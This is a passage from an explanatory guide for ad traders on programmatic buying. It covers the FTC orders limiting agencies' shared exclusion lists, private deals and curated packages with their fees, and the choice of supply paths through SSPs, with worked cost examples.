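| Made-for-advertising, fraudulent or pirate sites | Allowed | Allowed |
| News sites with poor reliability ratings | Barred | Allowed, with the doubt about ready-made lists at Omnicom and Havas |
| Opinion sites on one side of politics | Barred | Allowed |
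| Inclusion list of minority-owned publishers | Barred | Allowed |

Under the last row, an agency can follow the ANA's advice to protect minority-owned publishers when shortening a list, but only for clients that have asked for it.

The four 2026 orders exclude purchases "made by demand-side platforms" from their definition of media buying, but a trader would be unwise to rely on this to exempt programmatic buying from the ban on lists. The ban doesn't depend on that definition, and it covers any list that WPP uses to direct clients' placements. The orders do let agencies keep using a demand-side platform (DSP) that blocks sites under its own policies, provided the agency did not ask for those policies.

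### The count that goes to the FTC

Each group must send the FTC a compliance report one year after its order and then every year for four more years. Omnicom's first report was due in September 2026, and the first reports from WPP, Publicis and Dentsu are due in April 2027. Each report must include the number of times a publisher appears on exclusion lists "based on political ideology" that the agency developed or applied at a client's express direction. If 30 clients have told their agency to avoid an opinion site because of its politics, the count for that site is 30.

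The count does not have to name the clients, but the FTC can ask for the documents behind it. Some advertisers may hesitate to give a private instruction that will be counted in a government file. The count also has a large gap because it covers only exclusion lists. An inclusion list that omits the same opinion site keeps the ads off it just as effectively but isn't counted.

### The argument over the lists

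The FTC's case concerns rival agencies agreeing on a shared standard, whether or not the blocked sites deserved to be blocked. The six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings in 2023, or 52%. Agencies can compete on brand safety, with stricter ones offering more protection and looser ones offering a larger audience at lower prices. If the six apply one standard, a large advertiser that dislikes it has few other agencies to choose from. The FTC cites Supreme Court rulings that rivals may not agree to stop competing on the services they offer, and that a worthy social aim does not excuse such an agreement.

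The FTC quotes damaging documents. A 4As vice president said agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety. In 2019 a Publicis executive drafted a plan for the agencies to alert one another to content "to avoid and blacklist". In 2021 GARM's leader suggested that the definition of misinformation include "willfully misleading" content, giving the conservative site Breitbart as an example. GARM adopted the suggestion. The FTC argues that no agency would have narrowed its clients' choice of sites in this way unless it knew its rivals would do the same.

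That last step is the weakest. The gift-card experiment by Ahmad and colleagues suggests that advertising on misinformation sites can drive away a company's customers, so an agency could have good commercial reasons to keep its clients' ads off them whatever its rivals did. But this does not explain why the agencies agreed on the wording together.

NewsGuard replies that its ratings are journalism. It scores sites by published criteria, and agencies bought the scores because they found them useful. FIRE, the free speech organisation that represents NewsGuard in court, points out that low-scoring sites across the political spectrum have objected to their ratings, and that some conservative sites scored below their conservative competitors. If politics alone decided the scores, those competitors should have scored alike. Bias could still lower one side's average, and only comparing many sites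 by the same criteria would settle that.

In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC. It claims that the Omnicom condition bars the company from contracting with ratings services and punishes speech the FTC dislikes, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Sues FTC, Claims Omnicom/IPG Condition Unconstitutional*. NewsGuard also objected to a sweeping demand for its internal documents. The FTC rejected that objection, assuming for the sake of argument that some of NewsGuard's work is protected speech but finding no retaliation.

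The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* notes that the FTC has since withdrawn the demand, but that the Omnicom condition and the similar limits on the other agencies stayed in place. Federal appeals court judges have questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

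Neither side answers the other's strongest point. Even if NewsGuard judged every site independently and fairly, the agencies could still have broken the law by agreeing to apply one standard. But a finding that they did would not explain why the orders also forbid a single agency, acting alone, from using NewsGuard's ratings for all its clients.

Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, defended the Omnicom terms as a limit on collusion and on "pre-made" exclusion lists that draw advertisers into boycotts. He added that nobody would have to advertise beside content they did not want. Treating a ready-made list as a tool of collusion is plausible if rival agencies use the same list, but much less so if one agency chose it on its merits.

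### Did the lists move money?

A list shared by agencies can hurt a publisher more than separate lists would. Suppose a client of one large agency bids a CPM of $2.00 for a slot, a client of another bids $1.80, and the best bid from anyone else is $0.50. If only the first agency blocks the site, the publisher's price falls by a tenth to $1.80, but if both block it, the price falls by three quarters to $0.50. This is the FTC's theory of harm, and it is consistent with how the auction works.

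The FTC offers little evidence that this happened. Its complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu alleges that "many conservative publishers" lost revenue and had "dramatic declines" in their sales of ad space around the time GARM added misinformation to the Floor. It gives no amounts and does not compare these publishers with others. Sales can also fall because readers leave or ad prices drop everywhere. The $81 billion is what the six groups spent on all media for all clients, so it indicates their buying power, not how much they withheld.

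The emails come closer to showing actual purchases, but they also leave gaps. IPG described what it was doing, while Publicis described an option its clients could switch on, and none of the quoted messages shows how many did. The FTC does not show that the 2019 plan for mutual alerts ever took effect. It has better evidence that the standards persisted. Four days after GARM closed, WPP's buying arm told business partners that it would keep following the standards.

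Independent data point the other way, at least for the early years. Ahmad and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2021, when the Floor was already in force, most leading advertisers that used ad platforms still appeared on misinformation sites in an average week. The ratings that identified those sites came mainly from NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two of the organisations the FTC accuses of steering money away. But the data do not measure spending, and they end before GARM added the misinformation category.

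The lists changed where ads ran only if the campaigns would otherwise have bought from the listed sites, and some clients would have excluded those sites anyway. The FTC may have evidence on this from its investigation, but its complaint includes none. An agency-wide list could still have cost a small opinion site much of its income, because it applied to every campaign on the account, but the size of the effect is unknown.

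### What changes for the trader

Advertisers now have to do more of the research behind their own lists, as Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* predicted. A trader at one of the five remaining groups can leave lists against fraud, piracy and MFA sites on the agency's main account. Lists that involve politics, news reliability or diversity belong in the individual advertiser's account, so that they don't apply to clients that never asked for them. In Adobe's DSP, an advertiser's list overrides the account-wide one, so the trader must copy the fraud and MFA entries into the client's list.

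Agencies need to review their old lists first, because they had to end barred practices promptly. If nobody knows why a news site is on the agency-wide list, the trader can check the site against current fraud and made-for-advertising (MFA) data and take it off the list if neither gives a reason to keep it there.

The client has to approve any list based on the forbidden grounds before the trader uses it. The orders require "express direction" without prescribing a form, so a dated email from someone with authority over the client's advertising is a sensible minimum. An account manager's belief about what the client would want does not count as direction. Agencies may still discuss placements with a client, most safely by asking an open question about which content it wants to avoid. Sending a finished list with the question comes close to what Ferguson set out to stop. At Omnicom or Havas,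 a request for a ready-made ratings list should go to the agency's lawyers first.

The trader should keep the client's instruction, each dated version of the list, the campaigns that used it and the reason for each exclusion. Whether an exclusion belongs in the yearly count depends on the reason. A client that avoids a site for its politics clearly adds to the total, but one that avoids it for a poor reliability score may not, because the count covers "political ideology", which is narrower than the full set of forbidden grounds. The agencies must keep important correspondence about these reports for five years, and the FTC can inspect relevant records on 30 days' notice, or five days' notice at Omnicom.

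If the client gives no instruction, the campaign runs without such a list. It may still buy few ads on news and opinion sites, because the trader's inclusion list, built on price and viewability, can leave them out. The orders allow this if the trader really chose sites on those grounds.

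## Buying through private deals and curated packages

An inclusion list limits where a campaign may buy, but the publishers on it have no agreement with the buyer and can sell the same slots to anyone. In a private deal, a buyer and a seller agree on terms beforehand, and a deal ID in the bid request identifies the slots covered by the deal. Deals account for over 60% of programmatic spending, according to a December 2024 ANA study cited by PPC Land. They date from the early 2010s, when publishers wanted to reserve slots, prices and priority for chosen buyers without going back to faxed order forms (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining deal ID*).

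### Who commits to what

In September 2013 a task force of the IAB, the American trade association for online advertising, sorted automated sales into the open auction and three kinds of deal. Traders still use all three kinds of deal, mostly under Google's names.

| Kind of deal | Price | What the seller commits to | What the buyer commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only auction ("private auction") | An agreed floor, then the highest bid | Letting several invited buyers bid | Nothing |
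| Fixed price without commitment ("preferred deal") | Fixed | Offering the slot to one buyer first | Nothing |
| Guaranteed volume ("programmatic guaranteed") | Fixed | Delivering an agreed number of impressions | Buying them |

In a guaranteed deal, a person decides what the campaign will buy. One buyer and one publisher fix the price and the volume, and the software only carries out the reservation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining programmatic guaranteed deals*). OpenRTB has a field that marks these deals, and the DSP has to bid on them.

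With the other two kinds of deal, the DSP can decline every slot. Suppose an agency spends weeks negotiating a preferred deal, which gives it first refusal on a set of slots at a CPM of $12. If the DSP's model estimates that most of those slots are worth only $9, the DSP will not bid on them.

The drawback of a guarantee is that the buyer pays the agreed price for every impression, including the ones a model would have rejected. The Trade Desk, which sells bidding software, says the clothing retailer Old Navy cut its cost per household reached in live sports by 70% when it let the software choose among slots instead of buying guaranteed deals, though this is one advertiser's result.

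### The deal inside the bid request

Each slot in a bid request can carry a list of deals. In an example of Rijo's, a publisher's sales team agrees a $12 floor on sports video with one agency. The entry for that deal might look like this:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| id | A string that the SSP generates | Identifies the deal; the only compulsory field |
| bidfloor | 12.00 | Sets the lowest CPM the seller will take under the deal |
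| at | 1 | Makes the auction first-price (2 means second-price; 3 means the floor is the agreed price) |
| wseat | The agency's account number | Shuts out other buyers |
| wadomain | Empty | Could limit the deal to named advertisers |

Google adds its own field to identify the eligible buyers for each deal, according to Google's *OpenRTB Integration*. A DSP that bids under a deal copies the deal ID into its bid, and the exchange then applies the deal's terms.

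A separate flag, private_auction, applies to the whole slot. If the seller sets it to 1, the exchange accepts only bids made under the listed deals. If it is 0, open-market bids compete too. An agency with a negotiated $12 floor may therefore be bidding against open-market buyers who need to beat only the publisher's ordinary floor.

An agency might still accept those terms because the highest bid does not always win. Google lets publishers set an auction priority from 1 to 9 for each deal that does not guarantee volume, so a lower bid under a favoured deal can presumably beat a higher one. IAB Tech Lab recommends that sellers use a deal ID whenever they may award a slot for reasons other than price.

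A deal can also lift rules that apply to everyone else. In a private auction on Google's ad server for publishers, the publisher can switch off its ad content rules for the deal's buyer, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining deal exemption*. A trader in Display & Video 360 can exempt chosen deals from all of the advertiser's brand suitability settings. Google offers this option because those settings sometimes stop deals from delivering. Google's automatic protections still apply, as do the advertiser's exclusions of keywords, categories, apps and web addresses.

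### What the trader does

People settle the terms of most deals by phone, email or chat, and the deal ID records none of what they said, as AdExchanger's *The Trade Desk And PubMatic Are Done Pretending Deal IDs Work* explains. Traders can also choose a ready-made deal. OpenX, an SSP, had more than 1,000 ready-made deal IDs in February 2024. The Trade Desk's Deal Desk, which opened in June 2025, shows buyers a health score for each deal and offers that they can accept or amend on screen.

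The trader then enters the ID in the DSP. For years traders typed it in from an email, and one wrong character kept the deal from matching anything. Some SSPs now send their deals straight to the DSP. IAB Tech Lab advises attaching the ID to a line item rather than to the whole account or advertiser, so that one campaign's deal doesn't spread to the others.

The deal narrows the campaign only if the line item's other settings restrict it to buying under the deal. The line item can then buy only the slots that the seller has marked. If it may also buy in the open auction, the deal is one more source of slots among thousands, and the model may never use it.

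The bid has to clear the deal's floor, which can be higher than the floor in the open auction. Extra targeting is a more common trap. Say a deal covers a million slots a week:

- The campaign runs in one city, which has 3% of them: 30,000 slots.
- It wants an audience that makes up 10% of the visitors: 3,000 slots.
- It wins 30% of its auctions: 900 impressions.

At a CPM of $12, this deal spends $10.80 a week. Every condition looks reasonable in the settings, and nobody has made a mistake.

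When a deal spends little or nothing, the trader can find the fault by checking where the slots drop out. If no requests arrive, the ID may be wrong, the seller may have left the buyer's account off the deal, or the publisher may have no matching slots. If requests arrive but the DSP makes no bids, the cause is usually a campaign setting, such as an inclusion list without the publisher's domain, a narrow audience, or a bid below the floor. If the DSP bids and loses, the bid is too low, or the seller is favouring other buyers or blocking the ad. Google's *Understand Private Auction troubleshooting* describes a report that shows publishers their side of one deal at a time, starting with the number of ad requests.

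Attempts to fix private deals often fail. Will Doherty of The Trade Desk told AdExchanger that only one deal ID in ten reaches "meaningful scale". Kyle Dozeman of PubMatic, an SSP, said that troubleshooting could take days or weeks and that most deals never got past a verbal agreement. Both were promoting a new system for managing deals, so they had reason to make the old one look bad. A deal ID also costs almost nothing to create, so a high failure rate may only mean that sellers create many of them.

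Their remedy was the "commitment deal", which writes the budget and other terms into the software at the start, so both sides make more than a best-effort promise. Deal Desk now offers AI suggestions that can expand or modify a weak deal to find more ad slots. This helps spend the budget, but a trader who chose the deal for its particular publishers should check what the expansion adds.

Buyers should remove a deal from the campaign if it still doesn't deliver. If the line item can also buy elsewhere, the unused deal can stay in the settings for months, making it look as though the campaign is buying from chosen publishers.

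### Packages that someone else puts together

In all these cases the seller may be a publisher with its own sales team, but many deals come from a third party. Curation means packaging ad slots from one or many publishers, often with audience data, under one deal ID. The publisher connects its sites to an SSP and lets others package its slots. A curator defines the package, the SSP issues the ID, and the curator gives it to an agency, which enters it in its DSP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining curation*).

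Almost anyone with data or a buying budget can be a curator. The German trade association BVDW lists technology companies, publishers, media buyers and data providers as curators, and retailers and travel companies with customer records also act as curators. Microsoft's *Curated Deal Line Item API setup guide* defines a curated deal as an agreement between a buyer and a curator, so the publisher whose page carries the ad is not a party to it.

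Google's *REST Resource*, a technical reference for curated packages on its exchange, lists the criteria a curator can use, including publishers, web addresses, apps, countries, languages, devices, ad sizes, audience segments, a minimum predicted viewability (from 10% to 90%) and a minimum predicted click rate. All are optional, and a blank field excludes nothing. A curator could therefore build a package from a viewability minimum alone, without naming any publisher. Since made-for-advertising (MFA) sites tend to have high viewability, such a package would let them in unless the curator excluded them.

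The main technical argument for curation is that it loses less audience data. Each time a list of people passes from one platform to another, some of them fail to match. Rijo cites industry analyses that put the loss at 40% to 70% per handover. If half are lost each time, a list of 1,000 people shrinks to 250 after two handovers. A curator can avoid some of this loss by applying the data once, inside the SSP. SSPs and curators, which collect fees from curation, promote this argument the most.

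### How the curator gets paid

Jounce Media worked out the fees in early 2025 from bid requests, which often list one floor price for the open auction and another for each deal. AdExchanger's *Publishers* reports that Jounce found four patterns. The medians for fixed CPMs and the margins on static prices come from Playwire's *Takeaways from the April 2025 Jounce Report* (2025), a summary by a company that sells advertising services to publishers.

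| Pattern | Share of curated deals | How the deal's floor compares with the open floor |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | About 50% | The same |
| Percentage | 34% | Higher by a steady percentage; the median fee is 14% |
| Fixed CPM | 10% | Higher by a steady amount; the median is $0.48 |
| Static price | 7% | Unrelated to it; the gap is often over half the price |

A fixed CPM fee makes little sense for cheap slots. If a slot sells for $0.20 and the curator adds $0.25, the buyer pays $0.45 and the curator keeps 55% of it. On a $3.00 slot, the same fee is a small share of the price. Static prices are worse, because a curator might ask $15 for every slot in a package, including one that the publisher offers in the open auction for $4. Chris Kane, Jounce's founder, could not tell how the exchange, the data providers, the curator and the publisher split the other $11.

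Kane doesn't think curation raises the total cost of buying. He says SSPs now pay curators for a service that DSPs used to pay for, and publishers receive about as much as before. The median of 14% supports this for deals that charge a percentage. Playwire also gives a median margin of 30% for curated deals in general, but if half of them charge nothing, the figure must describe a smaller group, probably those with a fee.

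The way Google collects the fee can confuse a trader. Google deducts it from the bid before the bid enters the auction. Suppose a trader bids a CPM of $10.00 on a package with a 12% fee, for a slot with a floor of $9.00:

- $10.00 × 12% = $1.20 for the curator
- $10.00 − $1.20 = $8.80 entered in the auction

The $10.00 bid loses because the curator's 12% fee reduces it to $8.80, which is below the $9.00 floor. The trader sees only a bid above the floor and no impression, and may well conclude that the deal is faulty. To reach the floor, the trader would have to bid $9.00 ÷ 0.88, or $10.23. Even then, a rival without a curator would win with $9.01.

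A trader who knew about the 12% fee could raise the bid or buy the slot another way, but the fee may be hidden. On Google's exchange, a setting controls whether the curator's total fee, including data charges, is visible, and nobody can change that setting once the package exists. Equativ's *Manage deals with the API* describes a "curator margin" field, where the deal's creator enters a percentage. By contrast, when a trader adds audience data inside a DSP, the DSP names the provider and itemises the cost. Playwire's summary calls the loss of that information a step backward for the industry.

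### The Deals API

IAB Tech Lab's Deals API is a standard that would give buyers more information about deals. The SSP sends the DSP a description of a deal before any slot comes up for sale, so nobody has to copy the terms by hand. Hillary Slattery of IAB Tech Lab says that a typical media buyer works with 17 systems, five SSPs and three DSPs, and that each SSP labels its deals differently, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab releases Deals API to streamline programmatic transactions*. IAB Tech Lab says it released the draft in December 2025 and finalized version 1.0 on 6 February 2026.

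The deal's description identifies the company that sold it, the curator that packaged it and the system that hosts it, which can be three different firms. It also shows whether the package covers one publisher or several, whether anyone has added outside data, and whether the sites may change after the deal starts. A trader who cares where the ads run should check that last entry first.

The standard also has a field for the curator's fee, but it records only the type, which can be a percentage of spending, a flat fee, a CPM or none. In PPC Land's example, a curator that charges a $5 CPM enters the code for "CPM". One that charges $0.25 would enter the same code. The trader in the $8.80 example would learn that the curator takes a percentage, but would still have to ask how much.

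The specification warns that bid requests may not match a deal's description and tells buyers to repeat the deal's terms in their own targeting. If a deal covers only American slots, for example, the trader should also limit their own targeting to the United States. Version 1.0 has no way to negotiate or revise a deal. IAB Tech Lab plans for later versions to let every company in a deal see who else is involved, according to VideoWeek (2025). Deal proposals may go through OpenProposal, a draft standard for AI agents that act for buyers and sellers (Rijo, 2026).

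A final standard has no effect until SSPs and DSPs build it into their systems. Google released the first version of its own interface for curators in August 2026, according to its *Curation Partners API* (2026).

### What "private" still means

In March 2025 Jounce analysed 1.5 billion bid requests from 44 exchanges. The average request offered an open auction and 3.5 deal IDs. Packages from several sellers made up 73% of the bidding opportunities, open auctions 18.6%, and traditional deals with a single seller 8.7%.

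The figure is less dramatic than it sounds because Jounce counted ways to bid, not slots. If ten slots are each on sale in the open auction and under four deal IDs, there are 50 ways to bid. Only 20% of those are open auction, yet anyone can buy all ten slots. The average request in Jounce's data looks much like this. The percentages also don't measure spending. According to Playwire's summary, packages from several sellers probably account for less than 73% of it.

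A deal ID no longer implies that anything is reserved. Half the curated deals have the same price floor as the open auction for the same slot. Messer says that the same publishers appear in most deals, and that a big DSP may have over a thousand deal IDs to choose from for one impression, though it can bid on only one of them.

A curated deal can restrict where a campaign's ads run. If a line item buys only under one deal ID, the package works as an inclusion list, and the campaign buys different slots than it would without the deal. According to Playwire's summary, Jounce's May 2025 research found that curated deals move existing money between publishers, generally towards well-known ones and away from made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, and do not bring in new money. Publishers notice the shift but cannot explain it. Linda Chen of Chegg, an online learning company that carries ads, told AdExchanger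 that she had no way of knowing why certain budgets came to her.

In some private deals, the trader clearly chose the publishers. A guaranteed deal with one newspaper is among the most deliberate forms of programmatic buying, as is a package that an SSP assembles from the agency's own list of trusted sellers. Some of the deals without a fee are packages of this kind. In both cases, a person decided which publishers would get the money, and the deal ID only passes that decision to the exchange.

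With a ready-made package labelled "high viewability" or "live sports", the trader chooses a description and the curator chooses the sites, perhaps using a forecast that changes them every day. The buyer often sees only a name and a price. Delegating the choice can still be sensible, as it can with shared MFA lists, but an advertiser can read those lists and remove entries. According to Playwire, many curated deals also include resold slots, so the label does not guarantee a short route to the publisher.

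By Jounce's count, packages from several sellers outnumber single-seller deals by more than eight to one, so most deal IDs a trader sees will be somebody else's selection. The trader can find out which kind a deal is by asking the curator for the current list of domains, the rule for adding new ones and the fee, then comparing the list with the site report after a week of buying. If the curator won't supply the list, an advertiser who buys the package is leaving the choice of sites to the curator.

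Agencies under the FTC's orders have another reason to ask. If a package excludes low-rated news sites without disclosure, an agency could break those orders by offering it to clients who hadn't asked for it.

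## Choosing supply paths

After an advertiser has chosen its sites and deals, its DSP can often buy each slot through several supply paths. Each company that handles the money along a path can keep part of it. Supply-path optimization (SPO) means choosing which of these paths to buy through. Chris Kane of Jounce Media describes it in AdExchanger's *AdExplainer* as deciding which auctions to enter and which to ignore.

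### Why one slot reaches a DSP many times

Publishers used to offer each slot to one SSP at a time. They ranked the SSPs by past earnings, and if the top one found no buyer, the publisher's ad server tried the next. A lower-ranked SSP might have had a buyer willing to pay more, but the slot had often sold before that SSP's turn. Header bidding replaced the ranking with code on the page, called a wrapper, that offers the slot to many SSPs at once. Each SSP runs its own auction and returns its best bid, and the publisher takes the highest.

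Header bidding also multiplied bid requests. If a newspaper sends a slot to ten SSPs and a DSP is connected to all ten, the DSP receives ten requests for one impression. According to AdExchanger, SPO began in 2017, a few years after header bidding spread, because buyers could now drop a path without losing access to the slot.

Resale adds more requests, because the second SSP sends its own requests to many of the same DSPs. At the end of 2025 the average publisher had direct connections to 25 or 26 SSPs and authorised 16 or 17 to run resold auctions, according to Jounce's figures in AdMonsters' *Hot Topics, Straight Talk* (2025). Resold slots made up nearly 40% of display auctions and 28% of video auctions.

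Publishers have little reason to limit how many SSPs they use, because each one might bring a buyer that the others lack, and other companies pay most of the cost of processing the extra requests. DataBeat, a market research unit, found that 46% of the publisher domains connected to established SSPs could be reached by more than one path, according to PPC Land's *Same ad slot bid twice* (2026). DataBeat counted domains, so the figure doesn't show how much money the duplicates attract. In its later count of the files where the 50,000 largest American publishers list their authorised sellers, resellers gained a net 44,600 entries and direct sellers 10,300, according to Rijo's *Resellers gain 44,600 ads.txt lines to direct's 10,300, DataBeat finds* (2026).

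The ANA warns that an advertiser who buys through too many SSPs may bid against itself. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the advertiser's other bids don't raise the price directly, but it can still end up paying more. Suppose a DSP fails to recognise three requests as the same slot and bids $2.00, $2.20 and $2.50 because each SSP supplied slightly different data about the visitor. If the SSPs charge equal fees, the publisher takes the $2.50, and the advertiser pays the highest of its own three estimates. The DSP also records the two lower bids as losses, and a bid-shading model trained on those records may bid higher next time.

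### The records that identify a path

IAB Tech Lab maintains three standards that a buyer can use together to trace a path:

- **ads.txt** is a file on the publisher's own site. It lists every account, at every SSP, that may sell the publisher's slots, and marks each one DIRECT or RESELLER.
- **sellers.json** is a file on the SSP's site. It lists the accounts the SSP sells for, usually with the owner's name, and classes each owner as a publisher, an intermediary or both.
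- **The SupplyChain object**, or schain, is part of the bid request. It lists, in order, the companies that will receive payment for this particular slot.

Suppose a newspaper sells a slot through SSP A, and SSP A resells it through SSP B. If everyone has filled in the records correctly, they look like this:

| Record | Who supplies it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | The newspaper | SSP A, account 1234, DIRECT; SSP B, account 77, RESELLER |
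| sellers.json | SSP A | Account 1234: the newspaper, a publisher |
| sellers.json | SSP B | Account 77: SSP A, an intermediary |
| SupplyChain object | SSP A starts it and SSP B extends it | SSP A, account 1234; then SSP B, account 77; marked complete |

The DSP reads the chain in the bid request and looks up each entry in the other two records. If the newspaper never listed account 77, SSP B was not authorized to sell the slot and the DSP can refuse it. A reseller must copy the chain it received and add itself at the end, according to PPC Land's *SupplyChain object*. If a slot arrives without a chain, the reseller starts one and marks it incomplete.

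Three sets of companies maintain these records separately, so one typing error can make a legitimate chain fail the check. The fraud-detection company HUMAN Security examined bid requests from October 2023 and found that 79% carried a chain. Companies had marked 98% of those chains complete, but only 42% passed every test. HUMAN attributed most of the failures to faulty set-up rather than fraud. The files have improved since. By April 2026, 97.6% of bid requests led to a fully transparent sellers.json entry, according to Playwire's *Transparency Benchmarks* (2026), a summary of Jounce's monthly report.

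Transparent entries can still be wrong. Jounce found that 15% of the requests it classed as wasteful resale carried the label DIRECT, so a trader who filters on that label alone will let them through.

A company that handles a request but not the money doesn't appear in the chain. Some firms that run the wrapper on a publisher's page work this way. According to Playwire's *Supply Path Transparency Is Coming* (2026), a publisher that uses several managed wrappers can look entirely direct while it sends out duplicate requests. In 2026, IAB Tech Lab proposed a new version of the SupplyChain object that would also list these companies, with a code showing that they take no payment from the sale. Public comment closed on 21 August. MarTech's *Advertisers may finally see who really touches their bid requests* (2026) points out that chains would then look longer, and that a longer path may be worth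 more if each company on it does something useful.

None of the three records contains a fee.

### What the companies on a path keep

Intermediaries usually charge a percentage of the money that reaches them. If an advertiser bids $10.00 through one SSP that charges 15%, the publisher receives $10.00 × 0.85 = $8.50. With three intermediaries, each takes its percentage of what the previous one passed on:

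| Company | Fee | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the DSP | 15% | $8.50 |
| In the middle | 15% | $7.23 |
| Nearest the publisher | 20% | $5.78 |

Together they keep $4.22, or 42% of the bid. This is less than the sum of their percentages, 50%, because each later fee applies to a smaller amount.

These deductions, like a curator's fee, can push a bid below the floor. If the newspaper wants at least $8.00, the advertiser has to bid $9.41 through the single SSP and $13.84 through the three companies. A trader who sees only bids and wins might decide that the newspaper is expensive, when the fees along the path are raising the price.

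In the ANA's 2023 study, SSPs' fees ranged from 5% to 20%, while the share of an SSP's revenue that went to publishers ranged from 40% to 83%. A single fee of 20% would leave the publisher 80%, so an SSP that passed on only 40% was probably buying much of its supply from other intermediaries. Consistent with this, the share of inventory that an SSP accessed directly, rather than resold, ranged from 13% to 97%.

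In an April 2026 comparison by IAB Spain, publishers received 70% to 80% of the advertiser's money on direct paths and 40% to 50% on indirect ones, according to PPC Land. Even the direct figure is below the $8.50 in the example, presumably because the DSP and other services on the buyer's side also take a share.

### How a trader chooses

The trader starts with a DSP report that breaks down spending by publisher and SSP. The list can be long, since advertisers in the ANA's study bought the busiest sites through between six and 18 SSPs each. For each path, the trader uses the public records to check whether it is direct, asks the SSP about its fee, and notes how often the campaign wins. Here is an invented example for one newspaper:

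| Path | Publisher's share of a $10.00 bid | Requests | Impressions won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP A, direct | $8.50 | 100,000 | 12,000 | 12% |
| SSP B, direct | $9.00 | 60,000 | 9,000 | 15% |
| SSP C, reselling from A | $6.80 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| SSP D, direct, video only | $8.20 | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |

SSP C offers the same slots as SSP A and passes on less money, so the trader can drop it. SSP D wins almost as rarely as SSP C, but if it is the only one selling the newspaper's video slots, the campaign would lose those slots without it. A rule that cut every path with a win rate below 5% would drop both. Win rates on duplicated slots are also hard to interpret, because SSP C may lose mainly to the same campaign's higher net bid through SSP A.

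Cutting supply paths is easy. Tom Triscari, an adviser to the ANA, says SSP choices are "a check box away" in the DSP, and The Trade Desk listed more than 350 inventory partners at the time of the study. A trader can also block individual sellers within an exchange. According to PPC Land, Google's DSP has offered seller blocking to all users since April 2025 for 1.5% of media cost, or $1,500 on a $100,000 campaign. By IAB Spain's figures, a dollar moved from an indirect to a direct path delivers about 30 cents more to the publisher, so the trader would have to move at least $5,000 of that budget for publishers to gain the $1,500 the advertiser pays for the tool.

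The ANA suggests adding SSPs one at a time to avoid losing reach. The trader starts the campaign with one SSP, adds a second when the first can no longer spend the budget, and continues until spending is on schedule and another SSP would improve the results only slightly. The trader needs to compare fees before choosing the first SSP, because an early SSP gets credit for slots that a later one could have supplied at a lower fee.

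Kane, who advised the ANA, recommends using five to seven SSPs, with at least two paths to any inventory in case one fails. He says this gives access to close to 100% of supply. Jounce sells data on supply paths, so it gains when buyers take an interest in them, but large sites do tend to be available through almost every SSP. The average advertiser in the study used 19 SSPs, and only 38% of the companies in the ANA's survey said they had done any work to optimise their use of SSPs.

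Going from 19 SSPs to seven may change less than it seems. One SSP took close to 45% of spending in the study. If the same was true for the average advertiser, the other 18 shared 55%, and the 12 smallest had at most 37%. Much of that money would buy the same slots through another SSP, though the advertiser might pay less in fees.

Changing supply-side platforms (SSPs) changes where ads run if the SSPs sell different sites. Among the 25 largest SSPs in the ANA's study, eight had negligible spending on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, while MFA sites made up 71% of spending through another. Dropping that SSP would remove many MFA sites even from a campaign without a site list.

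The ANA also advises advertisers to agree with their DSP and agency that they will pay only for impressions bought through the named SSPs. Reed Smith's *Ad Bites 4 ANA Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* adds that advertisers should check whether any automatic buying settings keep to this list. With log-level data, an advertiser can check each impression against the list and refuse to pay for those bought through other SSPs.

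### Is the shortest path the best one?

Many buyers skip most of this work and take the path with the fewest companies. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *Optimizing Multi-Tier Intermediation in Programmatic Advertising*, argue that this can do harm. They model the market as a network in which publishers, intermediaries and buyers are points and possible sales are links. Their program looks for an unbroken path from a publisher to a buyer that meets two conditions. The total delay must stay within a limit, and enough money must reach the publisher:

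β × (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … > σ

Here β is the most the buyer will pay, each γ is one intermediary's fee, and σ is the publisher's floor. If the buyer will pay at most $10.00 and the fees are 15%, 15% and 20%, a sale is possible only if the floor is below $5.78.

The program then chooses the path and the prices together. It adds the logarithms of each participant's gain: the buyer's saving against its budget, the publisher's income above its floor, and each intermediary's fee. A logarithm falls steeply as a gain approaches zero, so the total drops sharply if anyone on the path gains almost nothing.

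To build the network, the researchers narrowed 2.4 million domains to 5,315 publishers with an ads.txt file and signs of header bidding. The publishers' files held about five million entries, or roughly 940 each. An automated browser visited the sites and recorded live auctions. These never showed more than one intermediary between publisher and buyer, because a browser can't observe what SSPs do on their own servers. The researchers filled in the longer chains from ads.txt and sellers.json. Where a chain ended without a buyer, they attached one by matching names or, failing that, by an arbitrary rule. They also had to assume the publishers' price floors and a 10% fee for every intermediary.

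The main test covered one pair with unusually many connections, the Indonesian news site detik.com and the ad-buying company RTB House. The program and the shortest-path rule chose equally good paths at all three time limits, and about 65% of the buyer's money reached the publisher. The researchers also simulated a market in which each intermediary passes the slot to the neighbour with the highest past bids, ignoring the rest of the path. This method did just as well at the strictest limit, but it took a seven-hop path at the middle limit and found no valid path at the loosest.

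A separate test with unequal fees gives stronger reason to doubt the shortest-path rule. For 50 pairs of publishers and buyers, the researchers raised the fee of the busiest intermediary on the path, ten percentage points at a time. In 45 cases the program had moved to another path by the time the fee reached 20%. In four it never moved, because the intermediary had no competitor. A buyer who only counts the companies on a path would miss such a fee increase. For example, a path with one SSP that charges 40% passes on $6.00 of a $10.00 bid, while a path with two SSPs that charge 10% each passes on $8.10.

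Bădică and Bădică go further and argue that always taking the shortest path deprives intermediaries of income, so a healthy market has to accept higher total fees. Their results don't show this, since the shortest path did as well as the program's choice wherever they compared the two. The argument depends on the goal they gave the program, which treats an intermediary's income as a benefit in its own right. An advertiser has no reason to share that goal unless the intermediary does something for the money, such as finding buyers for a small publisher. The researchers also used time limits of 3 to 3.8 seconds, although they put typical limits at 200 to 300 milliseconds. With typical limits, a long path might fail for lack of time whatever its fees.

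### Requests that never reach the trader's settings

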